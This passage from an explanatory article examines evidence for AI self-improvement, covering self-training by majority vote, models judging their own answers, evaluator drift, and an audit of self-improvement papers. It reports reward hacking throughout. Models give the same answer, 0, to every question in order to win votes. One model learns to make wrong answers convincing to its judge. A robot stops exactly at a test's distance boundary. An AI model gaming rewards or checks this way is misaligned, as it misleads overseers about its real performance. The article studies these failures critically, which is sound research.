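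On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had started giving nearly the same answer to every question, which won every vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from another model. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, that model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so they all received full reward.

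Shafayat and colleagues could keep the gains by stopping training early, but they needed a small set of questions with correct answers to tell when to stop. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance under majority voting also fell sharply with three other models. Training stayed stable in a variant that grades answers to each question against the most common answer to a rephrased version. This variant makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that always answered 0 would still earn full reward.

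Some of the early gains may not come from the votes. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when training without an answer key works, and gains can come from spurious rewards or from test questions that were already in the training data. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues tested the same model as Shafayat's group and found that random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by roughly 20 points, compared with just under 30 for rewards based on correct answers. The training probably brought out skills the model already had.

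Self-training has worked better where something outside the model can check the result. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. It needed no human games or answer key because the rules determine who has won.

### A judge that learns to say yes

A developer can ask the model whether an answer is right, instead of counting votes. This should help if the model is better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the *generation–verification gap*.

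Suppose a model is right half the time and, as a judge, accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 45 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so the kept answers are 75% right, and training on them could raise the model's accuracy towards 75%. But the remaining errors are then mostly ones the judge doesn't catch. If it catches none of them, the next batch of kept answers will be only about 73% right, and the improvement stops because the judge can no longer filter out the model's errors.

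In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested what happens when training continues against such a judge. A small model answered school arithmetic questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and learned to prefer answers like those it had accepted. Zhou stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low, and tracked that accuracy with a key that neither the model nor the judge saw.

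| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

These figures cover 1,319 questions. The first two rows are averages of three runs, and the last row comes from one run. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the correct answers, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's approval did not rise. The problem therefore came from training against the judge.

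Other judges also missed the new errors. A model from a different company accepted 48% of the wrong answers before the training and 57% afterwards. Requiring three judges from different companies to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. We'd expect this from models that tend to make the same mistakes.

Zhou found that it worked well to make the judge commit to its own answer before considering the model's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was merely told to recompute the solution. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge could solve about 93% of the questions, so it should wrongly accept at most about 7%.

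That remedy depends on a judge that can solve the questions. Zhou's judge was much better at the arithmetic than the model it judged, whose ability he had deliberately limited. A judge that could solve only 20% of the questions would offer no useful guarantee, though it might still reject many wrong answers if its mistakes differed from the model's. The hardest questions also leave the most room for deception, because a model gets many more of them wrong and could learn to make those wrong answers convincing. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, its accuracy was about 84%, and the judge overstated that figure by only nine points.

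### When the judge changes as well

Some systems that revise themselves also revise their judges, which makes scores from different months hard to compare. A higher score may mean that the system has improved or that the judge has become more generous. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, call changes in the criteria for judging updates *evaluator drift*. Pu and colleagues cite research in which AI-written reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse.

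Gong and colleagues recommend keeping frozen snapshots of earlier systems and having both the old and new judges score them under the same conditions. They present this as a proposal and do not test it. Suppose a system scored 60 last year and its successor scores 74 today, but the developers have replaced the judge in the meantime. Rescoring might give these results:

| | Old judge | New judge |
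|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot | 60 | 72 |
| New system | 61 | 74 |

Each judge's scores show an improvement of only one or two points. Most of the reported 14-point gain comes from the change of judge, since the new judge scores the unchanged snapshot 12 points higher than the old one did.

Chen and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves a program that writes mathematical proofs and also improves the models that grade them. Its developers check each new grader against a fixed set of objective or human marks. But the panel that marked the final proofs included the system's own grader, whose marks made the program appear better than a version that people had designed. Without those marks, the program scored 4.03, slightly below the human-designed version's 4.08.

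Rescoring works best when the judges agree about how much the system has improved. Suppose the new system gains one point according to the old judge and 15 according to the new one. The new judge might be recognising correct answers that the old judge couldn't, or it might share the new system's mistakes. People can find out which by marking some of the disputed answers, but if those answers are beyond human grasp, they can't tell whether the new judge is better, just as they couldn't tell whether the new system was.

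A fixed judge also becomes less useful as systems produce kinds of answers and errors that it wasn't designed to handle. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest adding new tests while keeping the old ones, so that each new judge evaluates some of the same systems as the previous one.

### A better product or a better process?

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues audited the evidence behind claims of recursive self-improvement. They searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for that phrase and close variants, and found 173 papers. Of these, 114 ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result, and 90 described their own system as recursively self-improving.

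The audit distinguishes claims about the *product*, the final system, from claims about the *process* that produced it. A higher score on a fair test is evidence that the product is better. It doesn't show that the loop would succeed again if rerun, or that the system has become better at improving itself. The table shows how many papers reported each kind of evidence.

| Evidence reported | Papers |
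|---|---|
| Some test beyond the tasks used during development | 81 of 90 |
| A test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| A comparison with another method given the same budget | 33 of 90 |
| Two or more complete reruns of the loop, each tested separately from development | 20 of 90 |
| A fair comparison of an earlier and a later proposer | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better one |

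The last row matters most for Good's idea that each machine could design a better one. Suppose any proposer would improve the system by one point early in a run and by eight points later. The later proposer will then appear eight times as good as the earlier one, although it is no better. A fair comparison gives both proposers the same starting system and the same budget, then tests what each produces.

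In one of the four papers that made this comparison, the updated proposer gained 7.2 points and the original gained 4.9, starting from the same system. In another, an older study called STOP, the self-improved proposer helped with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. A separate project, AIDE², compared a proposer discovered by the system with one designed by people. Their final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

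Several papers also recorded gains that disappeared outside the loop. In one robotics project, the gate accepted changes only after they passed several tests, including one on a task kept out of development, yet the robot never completed its intended task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object checked whether the robot had come within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at the boundary. In another project, one version scored 92.8 on its development tasks but scored within a point of the original system on different tasks. A third project had a better result, with its coding agent rising from 50.8% to 93.2% on its development tasks and gaining 10 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks.

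We can't infer from such cases how often self-improvement fails, because most papers did not report the two kinds of score in a way that would reveal a difference. The search also missed similar work that doesn't use the search phrase, though 20 well-known papers, most from outside the search, showed much the same pattern.

The audit itself relied partly on a language model, which read the papers first and proposed how to classify each one. When a person independently classified 30 of them, the person and the model disagreed on 177 points, and a third reader agreed with the person on 174. Among the papers in that sample that called their own systems self-improving, only 45% had tested on tasks that played no part in choosing changes, compared with 60% in the full audit. The model had overstated the independence of the tests, so the table's figures probably make the evidence look somewhat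 stronger than it is.

### What laboratories report about their own research

The most advanced self-improvement loops run inside AI companies, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, although people still mostly chose the research directions. This figure doesn't measure how much faster or better the research has become, and it would also rise if Claude wrote a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

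Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, which is closer to research ability. Anthropic's own models rate the work, and they may share blind spots with the models that did it. A newer rater may also rate the same work higher or lower than an older one did. The company could test for this drift by having old and new raters assess the same records. People who know the projects could also rate a random sample without seeing the models' ratings.

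In September 2026, Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is compatible with a rising index. If people are waiting for experiments to finish or for computing capacity, having Claude lead more of the work may not speed up the research much. A system can also take over many tasks that were never slowing the research down.

The closest thing to an independent check is METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, which appeared two months later. METR estimated that the pace nearly doubled, but the estimate covers only well-defined tasks, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's research as a whole is moving twice as fast.
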